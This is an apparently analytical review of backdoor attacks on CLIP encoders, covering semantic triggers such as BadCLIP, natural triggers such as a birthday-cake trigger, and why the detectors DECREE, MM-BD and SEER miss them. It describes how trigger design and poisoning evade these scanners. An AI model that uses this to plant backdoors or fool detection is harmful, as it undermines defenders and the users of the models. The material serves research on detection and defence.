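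Some experimental evidence suggests that semantic triggers have a head start. In their 2026 paper, Liang and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 version of CLIP on poisoned data they had prepared with the ResNet-50 version. The BadCLIP trigger then worked 89% of the time and the BadCLIP++ trigger 99%, while no other attack in the comparison exceeded 0.1%. Abdelraheem and colleagues showed that fixed triggers can work on this architecture, so the training in this experiment was probably strong enough to complete a partly formed connection but too weak to build one from nothing. The semantic patches might also have fooled the ViT-B/32 model before any poisoning, but the published comparison has no baseline that tests this.

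The weak point of the explanation is the assumption that less change makes a backdoor harder to detect. DECREE, MM-BD and SEER examine the finished model without comparing its weights with the original ones. Training raises p until it is close to 1, whatever its starting value. A semantic trigger could therefore require less change and still be just as easy to detect as a fixed visual one.

### DECREE's scores in the BadCLIP paper

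The 2024 paper includes a small test with DECREE, which flags encoders with a PL¹ below 0.1.

| Encoder | PL¹ |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.167 |
| BadCLIP | 0.136 |
| BadEncoder | 0.054 |
| Carlini and Terzis's attack | 0.054 |
| Blended | 0.048 |
| TrojVQA | 0.017 |

DECREE flags four of the backdoored encoders but not the one backdoored with BadCLIP. Liang and colleagues also note that the pattern recovered from the BadCLIP encoder is spread evenly over the image, like the pattern from the clean encoder, while the other four patterns form clumps.

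This comparison is not tightly controlled. The values for the clean encoder, BadEncoder and Carlini and Terzis's attack are identical to those in examples published with DECREE in 2023, so they probably come from there. The two backdoored encoders in those examples had different training data, and their trigger was a white square of 24 × 24 pixels, more than twice the area of BadCLIP's 16 × 16 patch. Only Blended and TrojVQA may be directly comparable with BadCLIP, and each is represented by one encoder. One encoder per attack is a poor guide to how often DECREE detects that attack, since TrojVQA has by far the most suspicious score here but DECREE flagged only 40% of the TrojVQA models in the 2026 test.

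### What each detector should see

The explanation does not predict the same effect for all three detectors, because they measure different things.

DECREE should do worse if a semantic trigger leaves more of each photograph's own content in its embedding, because DECREE would then need a larger pattern to remove that content. A semantic trigger could leave a lot of it and still work, since an attack succeeds whenever "banana" is the best match, by however small a lead, even if the triggered images have quite different embeddings. Suppose each triggered embedding, scaled to length 1, is the sum of a part shared by all the images and a part of its own, and that these own parts are unrelated to one another. The similarity between two images is then the square of the shared part's length. DECREE requires a similarity of 0.99, which limits the own part to a length of 0.1. At the 0.78 that Carlini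 and Terzis measured, the own part has a length of about 0.47.

SEER should be less affected. Its threshold corresponds to a similarity of 0.95 between the images and the target vector, which still allows each image a component of about 0.31 outside the target direction. If a semantic trigger's initial closeness to "banana" matters at all, it should help SEER. In the ideal case, where the clean model already responds to the patch, SEER could even raise a false alarm on that model.

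If this explanation is right, MM-BD should be clearly worse at detecting semantic triggers than fixed ones. Even in a clean model, its search for a large margin can combine yellow curves with other features the encoder associates with "banana". A backdoor that links a white square to "banana" gives the search an additional feature to use, which may raise the margin beyond what the natural features allow. A semantic trigger mostly strengthens features the search could have used anyway, so the margin should grow less.

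The 2026 results do not follow this order. Detection fell almost as much for SEER as for DECREE from the fixed triggers to the two semantic ones, and much less for MM-BD. MM-BD's small drop is weak evidence because its list of classes may not have included "banana". SEER's drop is harder to reconcile with the explanation.

### Where the triggered images end up

Another experiment in the 2026 paper gives better evidence that fixed triggers create something new. Liang and colleagues froze each backdoored image encoder and trained a simple classifier on its embeddings of clean, labelled ImageNet photographs. They tested how often the trigger still made the classifier answer "banana".

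| Attack | ASR with captions (zero-shot) | ASR with the new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.0% | 0.19% |
| Blended | 99.6% | 0.01% |
| WaNet | 98.4% | 0.00% |
| SIG | 89.5% | 0.00% |
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 76.0% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 87.4% |

The zero-shot test compares an image with captions, while the new classifier has learnt to recognise the embeddings of real banana photographs. CLIP places images and captions in separate regions of the embedding space, so an image can move closer to captions about bananas without moving in among the photographs of bananas. Fixed triggers seem to have this effect, whereas the new classifier labels most images with a semantic trigger as bananas.

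The result was similar on CIFAR-100, where a related class had to be used in place of "banana". The rates were 48% for BadCLIP, 87% for BadCLIP++, and at most 4.2% for every other attack. CIFAR-10 was an exception, with WaNet reaching 31% and BadCLIP only 8%. The embedding of BadCLIP's patch is close to those of banana photographs as well as to that of the word, so the ImageNet result may reflect closeness to images more than closeness in meaning.

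None of the three detectors tests for this difference. DECREE does not account for where the image embeddings cluster, MM-BD measures only one class's margin over the others, and SEER's target vector can move almost anywhere. A defender could add the recovered pattern to clean photographs and check whether their embeddings fall in a region that no ordinary photograph occupies. If the shortcut explanation is right, this check should separate fixed triggers from semantic ones more sharply than the existing scores do.

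### A tighter cluster that is harder to find

BadCLIP++ reports a result that this explanation does not easily account for. Liang and colleagues mapped the embeddings with t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two for plotting. They measured each group's spread with an ellipse fitted to its points and with the convex hull, the smallest convex outline that contains them all.

| Embeddings | Area of the ellipse | Area of the hull |
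|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8,448 | 327 |
| BadCLIP | 4,586 | 397 |
| BadCLIP++ | 3,300 | 299 |

On both measures, the BadCLIP++ cluster is roughly a quarter smaller than the BadCLIP cluster. DECREE and SEER search for tight clusters, so both should find BadCLIP++ more easily, but each flagged it less often than BadCLIP. If semantic triggers escape detection because they leave the images loosely clustered, BadCLIP++ should have the looser cluster.

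The areas are weak evidence, though. t-SNE is designed to keep neighbouring points together, but it does not preserve distances and can shrink one cluster while stretching another. The two measures also give opposite results for BadCLIP, whose cluster is 46% smaller than the clean one by the ellipse but 21% larger by the hull. The ellipse around the clean points has 26 times the area of the hull, even though the hull encloses every point. The paper does not explain this, and the two areas may not be on the same scale.

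A bigger gap is that the map includes no fixed trigger. It compares only semantic triggers, so it cannot show whether BadNets images form a tighter or looser cluster than BadCLIP images. It would be more useful to compare the plain average cosine similarity between triggered images for BadNets, BadCLIP and BadCLIP++, which anyone with the models and their triggers could compute in minutes. A value above 0.99 for BadCLIP++ would mean that a suitable small patch exists and DECREE's search failed to find it.

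### Other explanations for the missed backdoors

Attack strength is another possible explanation, since a backdoor that rarely works may leave little trace. MM-BD's original tests gave some support to this explanation, and DECREE's designers set aside attacks that seldom succeed. It may help to explain why SSBA, which worked only half of the time in the 2026 test, was hard to find. It cannot explain why BadCLIP++ was hard to find, because its trigger almost never failed. A moderately weak backdoor can also be easy to detect. Jindal and colleagues report that CLIP-Inspector reliably found a variant of Bai and colleagues' attack that worked 64% of the time. However, scanning a model when it is downloaded can miss backdoors like those in *Poison-then-Hide*, which become active only after fine-tuning.

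The form of the trigger also matters, whatever its meaning. *BEAGLE* (2023) uses WaNet, among other attacks, to illustrate that an inversion method that works on one attack may fail on another. Jindal and colleagues tested three methods on 40 backdoored models. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a compact patch, identified the right target in only 4. Pixel Backdoor, which searches for a trigger that changes few pixels, identified it in 24, including all ten models with Blended but only two of the ten with WaNet. CLIP-Inspector, which lets every pixel change slightly, identified it in 37. None of the four attacks relied on closeness in meaning, so a poor match between trigger and search is enough to hide a backdoor. This probably explains some of DECREE's trouble with WaNet and SIG, but it doesn't apply to BadCLIP and BadCLIP++, which both use small patches, the form DECREE is designed to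 find.

The search may also fail. *Pick your Poison* (2023) notes that Neural Cleanse can get stuck in local minima, solutions that no small change improves, and so miss the patch backdoors it was designed to find. DECREE may have had a similar problem with BadCLIP. The real patch covers 0.5% of the image and would score about 0.005 as a DECREE solution, yet DECREE returned a pattern 27 times larger. Either the real patch does not bring the similarity above 0.99, or the search missed it. Only the first possibility, in which the embeddings form a looser cluster, would fit the shortcut explanation. Given a target class, Sun and colleagues' InverTune reconstructed a BadCLIP trigger that worked 90% of the time. An optimiser can therefore find a working trigger in such a model, though InverTune does not require the embeddings to be nearly identical.

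Liang and colleagues publish a map of the pattern that DECREE recovered from a BadCLIP++ model. The map has no hotspots and resembles the one for a clean model. They conclude that the trigger is deeply embedded in the semantic space, but a search that got stuck could also produce such a map.

It is less clear why a search should get stuck on semantic patches in particular. Their fine detail seems an unlikely cause, because in DECREE's original tests on small CIFAR-10 encoders, detailed patterns were easier to detect than a plain white square. The white square scored 0.037, a square of random texture 0.016, and an optimised pattern from an older attack called TrojanNN 0.019, where a lower score means easier detection.

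Thresholds tuned on ordinary patches are probably the least important explanation. A threshold affects whether a detector flags a model, but not the gap between the average scores of backdoored and clean models. Under both DECREE and SEER, that gap was far smaller for BadCLIP++ than for BadNets. A better threshold might still have caught some individual backdoored models. In the 2024 comparison, any cut-off between 0.136 and 0.167 would have flagged BadCLIP, but the comparison reports only one clean encoder, so the number of false alarms it would have caused is unknown.

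### Everyday objects as triggers

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested the other kind of semantic trigger, a nameable object, on face recognition. They photographed ten volunteers with and without objects such as sunglasses and a bandana, and trained models to identify anyone wearing the object as a chosen person. A quarter of the training images contained the trigger. On one common architecture, six of the seven objects worked at least 98% of the time.

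Neural Cleanse missed most of these backdoors. The rates below appear to come from ten models per object, one for each possible target person.

| Trigger object | Backdoored models flagged by Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 60% |
| White tape | 30% |
| Sunglasses | 10% |
| Bandana | 0% |
| Outlined tattoo | 0% |
| Filled-in tattoo | 0% |

Even if meaning helps explain the low rates, the trigger's closeness to the target cannot be the reason, because a bandana is no closer in meaning to a particular person's identity than a white square is to a banana. Wenger and colleagues make a different suggestion while discussing another defence, which looks for unusual neuron activity. They found that neurons responded similarly to faces with and without the objects, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.86, and propose that models may already have learnt features that represent real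 objects. If so, such objects would be hard to detect as triggers whatever the target is.

A simpler possible explanation is that the trigger varies between photographs. Neural Cleanse looks for one pattern in one place, but a real bandana folds differently and sits in a slightly different position each time. Size may also contribute, since sunglasses and bandanas cover a lot of a face, although the tattoos are small and Neural Cleanse missed them completely. Separating these explanations would require running Neural Cleanse on models whose trigger is a single picture of a bandana, pasted in the same place every time.

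In the concept-confusion study, DECREE flagged none of ten CLIP models with triggers such as a clock or a mirror, which agrees with the face-recognition result. Neither finding separates the effect of real objects being familiar from the effect of their changing appearance.

### An experiment that could decide

No published study seems to vary closeness in meaning while holding everything else constant. Even BadNets and BadCLIP++, the closest pair in the 2026 test, differ in their patterns, captions and training.

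A cleaner test would keep the triggers the same and change the targets. Researchers could take 20 small pictures of common objects, all the same size, and use each picture as a trigger in two groups of models. In the first group, the target is the word for the pictured object, so a picture of a clock has the target "clock". In the second, the target is the word for a different object in the set. Every picture and every word would appear equally often in both groups, so differences in colour or detail would cancel out. The poisoning rate, trigger positions and caption style would also stay the same. Three training runs for each combination would give 60 models per group, enough to detect a fairly large difference. A third group with abstract patches would test whether familiar objects are harder to find regardless of the target.

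If closeness helps, the matched pictures will reach a given attack success rate sooner, so stopping both groups at 95% would give them different amounts of training. The researchers should compare the groups once at equal success rates and once after equal training. They should also add each picture to photographs and test them on the untouched CLIP model, because a picture of a clock may produce the answer "clock" without any backdoor. The clean comparison models should get the same extra training on the same image-text pairs, without the poison.

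Finally, each detector should run twice on every backdoored model, once from its usual starting point and once from the real trigger. If the detector misses a backdoor, comparing the two runs would show whether the backdoor left no detectable signal or the search failed to find it. Defenders can't run this test on a suspect model because they don't know the real trigger.

| Result | Explanation it would favour |
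|---|---|
| Matched pictures look less suspicious from both starting points | the shortcut explanation |
| Matched pictures look less suspicious only from the usual starting point | a failure of the search |
| All pictures of objects escape more often than abstract patches, whatever the target | familiarity with the object |
| Matched pictures escape more often after equal training, but not at equal success | attack strength |
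| No difference between the groups | some other property of BadCLIP and BadCLIP++ |

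## Clean models that contain triggers nobody planted

If a small picture of a clock makes an untouched CLIP model label every photograph "clock", the model contains a working trigger even though no attacker planted it. Researchers call this a natural or intrinsic backdoor. These backdoors complicate tests of detectors, because testers usually call a model clean if they planted nothing in it.

### The birthday cake

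OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains its own versions of CLIP, released a ResNet-50 model trained on CC12M, a collection of about 12 million image-text pairs from the web. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, report that this model has a natural trigger that makes it match almost any photograph with a caption about a birthday cake. They came across it while looking for poisoned images in training data.

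They started with CC3M, the smaller Conceptual Captions dataset, of which they could still download 2.3 million pairs. They trained a CLIP model on these pairs without poisoning any, and gave each image an outlier score:

$$\text{DAO}(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o}\left(\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}\right)^{\text{LID}_o}$$

Here q is the image's embedding, and the sum runs over its k nearest neighbours o in a random batch (k = 16). d_k is the distance from an embedding to its own k-th nearest neighbour, and LID_o estimates how many dimensions the data has around o. A score well above 1 means the image is more isolated than its neighbours. A batch of 2,048 pairs contains, on average, less than one image from a group that makes up 0.03% of the data. An image from that group therefore has only unrelated neighbours in the batch and can get a high score, even if it has hundreds of near-copies elsewhere in the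 dataset.

Huang and colleagues looked through the top-ranked images by hand. Some were placeholders reading "this image is no longer available". Others were similar pictures of a birthday cake, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". The cake pictures appear 798 times in CC3M, about 0.03% of the dataset. That is more than enough for a backdoor, since a patch on 0.01% of the images gave a 100% attack success rate in a ResNet-50 model when they poisoned CC3M on purpose.

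Nobody seems to have planted this trigger. The caption reads like the title of a stock-image series, though Huang and colleagues did not trace where the pictures came from. They call the trigger unintentional and "suspect" it is a natural backdoor.

To test this, they searched for a trigger in their own CC3M model and in the OpenCLIP model. As in Neural Cleanse, the search adjusts a mask m and a pattern Δ. If S is the similarity between the triggered images and the cake caption, it minimises

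$$-S+\alpha\lVert m\rVert_1+\beta\big(TV(m)+TV(\Delta)\big)$$

where TV, the total variation, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign, without which the search would push the images away from the caption.) On ImageNet photographs, the recovered trigger worked 92.38% of the time in the CC3M model and 98.92% in the OpenCLIP model. The instructions for the team's code, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *detect-clip-backdoor-samples*, give 98.8% as the expected result for the OpenCLIP model.

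An optimiser might produce such a trigger for any caption, so Huang and colleagues repeated the search with "a photo of great white shark" as the target. Two attempts gave triggers that worked 45.37% and 13.09% of the time. These results support their claim, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the cake search started from a picture of a cake, while the shark searches started from random pixels. ImageNet also has other shark classes that compete with "great white shark", but no class for birthday cakes.

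Huang and colleagues don't report how much of each photograph the recovered trigger covers. If the trigger is large and looks like a cake, "birthday cake" may be a reasonable answer. They also did not count the cake pictures in CC12M, so the link between those pictures and the OpenCLIP model is an inference. Training a model on CC3M without the 798 pairs would show whether those pairs cause the effect, but the paper reports no such test.

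The search also had the exact caption and a cake picture to start from, which a defender with only the model would lack. The case shows that the model responds to a cake trigger, but not that DECREE, MM-BD or SEER would have found it.

### Natural triggers in other models

Natural triggers seem to be common in ordinary classifiers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 natural backdoors in 56 normally trained models downloaded for the study, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners found at most 65 of them. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one VGG16 image classifier assign 93.82% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to a single class. The planted patch shown for comparison covers 4.6%. In a model that judges whether film reviews are positive, inserting the word "tomatoes" reversed 90% of the verdicts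 tested.

Tao and colleagues set four conditions for a backdoor. The model must be accurate on ordinary inputs, the trigger must cause the wrong answer, the same trigger must work on most of the inputs it is meant for, and a person must still classify the altered input the same way as the original. None of these conditions requires an attacker. The birthday cake clearly meets the first three, but the fourth is hard to judge without knowing the trigger's size.

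They attribute natural backdoors mainly to the make-up of the training data, and to a lesser extent to the architecture and training method. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) cites similar findings for language models that process code, but notes that research on these is still limited.

The MM-BD paper gives a more specific cause. If the natural features of a class are very uniform, they can have the same effect as a trigger. Wang and colleagues call this an intrinsic backdoor and say that ruling out such cases in general is an open problem.

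They suggest that intrinsic backdoors may explain MM-BD's weaker results on point clouds, sets of points in space that outline an object. MM-BD correctly cleared 8 of 10 clean models and detected 7 of 10 attacked ones, although the attacks succeeded 99% of the time. It classified all 20 speech models correctly. Intrinsic backdoors are a plausible explanation for the misses as well as the false alarms, because a class with a naturally large margin can hide the attacker's target. But a detector with an actual false positive rate of 5% would flag at least two of ten clean models about 9% of the time, so the two false alarms could also be due to chance.

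Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers*, had already tried to separate intrinsic backdoors from planted ones. They found that, in some clean models, adding a single point near the objects of one class made the model assign most of them to another class. They think this happens because the two classes are similar in meaning. If so, the added point should also lie near objects of the target class, and the best position for it should vary from object to object. A planted trigger has one position that the attacker chose. Their score for a source class s combines these clues:

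$$r(s)=w(s)\,\frac{r_t(s)}{r_s(s)}$$

Here, r_s and r_t are the distances from the added point to objects of the source and target classes. The weight w is high when the best positions for individual objects lie in the same direction as the best common position. A planted trigger should therefore give a high score, and an intrinsic one a low score.

The test covered nine attacked classifiers and nine clean ones. With a p-value threshold of 0.05, the distance r_s alone would have flagged seven of the attacked models and four of the clean ones. The full score flags eight attacked models and no clean ones, which is a clear improvement, though on a small sample. The method also relies on the planted trigger being unrelated to the target, so it might well classify a semantic trigger like BadCLIP's as natural.

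### OpenAI's own text encoder

*Assimilation Matters* reports a "natural backdoor feature" in the CLIP text encoder that OpenAI released. The paper's detector, AMDET, looks for an artificial token vector that makes all the tokens in a prompt alike and changes the prompt's meaning. It found one in OpenAI's encoder. When the researchers loaded the vector into an image generator, it produced nearly identical pictures regardless of the rest of the prompt.

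This is good evidence that the vector can override a prompt, but weaker evidence of a backdoor that anyone could use, because the vector is a list of numbers and may not correspond to any text a user can type. *Assimilation Matters* compares it to a universal adversarial perturbation, a change that causes a model to make errors on many inputs without any poisoning. The evidence for OpenAI's encoder is a set of example pictures, with no success rate.

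The tests on other encoders give some idea of how common these vectors are. AMDET tries to exclude natural ones by checking how often the loss curves upwards around the vector. With a threshold of 60% of measurements instead of the usual 80%, it found every backdoored CLIP encoder, but only 63% of its alarms were correct. If there were equal numbers of clean and backdoored encoders, it would have flagged about 58% of the clean ones. With a 90% threshold, it missed a tenth of the backdoored encoders and, on the same assumption, would still have flagged about a quarter of the clean ones.

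The paper explains the difference in curvature by saying that training creates a planted feature at a low point of the loss, whereas the search only finds a natural feature afterwards. This isn't fully convincing, because AMDET's search minimises the same loss in both cases. If the search ran until it converged, it should end at a low point in a clean encoder too. The curvature may partly reflect how close the search was to converging when it stopped.

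### What "clean" means in a test

When "clean" means only that the testers planted nothing, a detector can be penalized for correctly finding a natural trigger. A perfect detector of working triggers would flag all 56 of Tao and colleagues' models, giving it a false positive rate of 100%. A weaker detector that missed the natural triggers would have a lower false positive rate and so score better.

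The same uncertainty applies to the 2026 test, in which MM-BD and SEER each flagged 10% of clean models. SEER's alarm may have been a mistake, or it may have come from a pattern that controls the model. Liang and colleagues report only detection rates and margins, so readers cannot tell which.

Excusing every false alarm as a natural backdoor would be just as wrong. Jindal and colleagues designed CLIP-Inspector assuming that a slight change to an image barely affects a clean model, and the weak triggers they recovered from their clean Caltech101 model fit that assumption fairly well. Testers could settle most cases by stamping the recovered pattern on new photographs and publishing its size and success rate, since the alarm was false if the pattern fails on those photographs.

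Natural triggers can also inflate the detection rate on backdoored models, because a detector that flags a model because of a natural trigger and misses the planted one can still get credit for a detection. MM-BD's original scoring rule and SEER's text success rate guard against this by checking the target, but DECREE's detection rate does not. Testers could scan each model before and after planting the backdoor and give no credit if the same pattern turns up both times.

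### Working, planted or dangerous

A detector could be used to test whether a model contains a working trigger, whether someone planted it, or whether it is dangerous in use, and each of these requires different evidence.

Trigger inversion can show that a model has a working trigger if the recovered pattern also works on photographs that the search did not use. A failed search doesn't rule out a trigger, because the search may have got stuck or targeted the wrong kind of pattern. The definition of a working trigger must also limit the pattern's size, since a pattern that hides the whole photograph will control any model.

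A large margin does not establish that a model contains a trigger, because MM-BD looks for one input with a large margin, and that input need not contain any pattern that works on other images. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on clean data with an extra term that rewarded a large margin for "truck". MM-BD flagged it with a p-value of 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹, lower than the 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ it gave a model they had poisoned. They point out that no honest developer would train a model this way, but the example shows that a large margin can arise without poisoned data. The class that MM-BD names is best used as a starting point for trigger inversion.

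Neither method can tell whether someone planted the trigger. If the suspect is a fine-tuned copy of OpenAI's CLIP, the defender can try the recovered trigger on the original. If it works equally well there, it probably predates the fine-tuning. If it works only on the copy, it arose later, but possibly by accident. Even the training data may not show whether the trigger was planted, since 798 similar pictures with the same caption look much like deliberate poisoning. The distinction is even less clear for semantic triggers. In the ideal case that Liang and colleagues describe for BadCLIP, the patch already works on the unpoisoned model, so the attacker would mostly be using a natural trigger.

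Tao and colleagues argue that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones because an attacker can exploit both. This is true of the mechanism, but only an attacker who plants a backdoor can choose a useful target, because a natural backdoor's target is an accident of training. The harm the birthday-cake trigger could do depends on the labels in use. The published test added the cake caption as an option alongside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If a user doesn't include that caption, the model cannot choose it, though the trigger might still push photographs towards another wrong label. An image search engine is probably more exposed, because anyone can search for birthday cakes.

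A defender who recovers a trigger can test it in her own product, which is better than relying on results from another use of the same model. Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) audited backdoored CLIP models in several uses in *Beyond Native Success* and found that an attack's success on its original task did not establish how exposed the model was in other uses. A backdoor they built into the text encoder strongly affected text-based image retrieval but had almost no effect on uses that involve only the image encoder.
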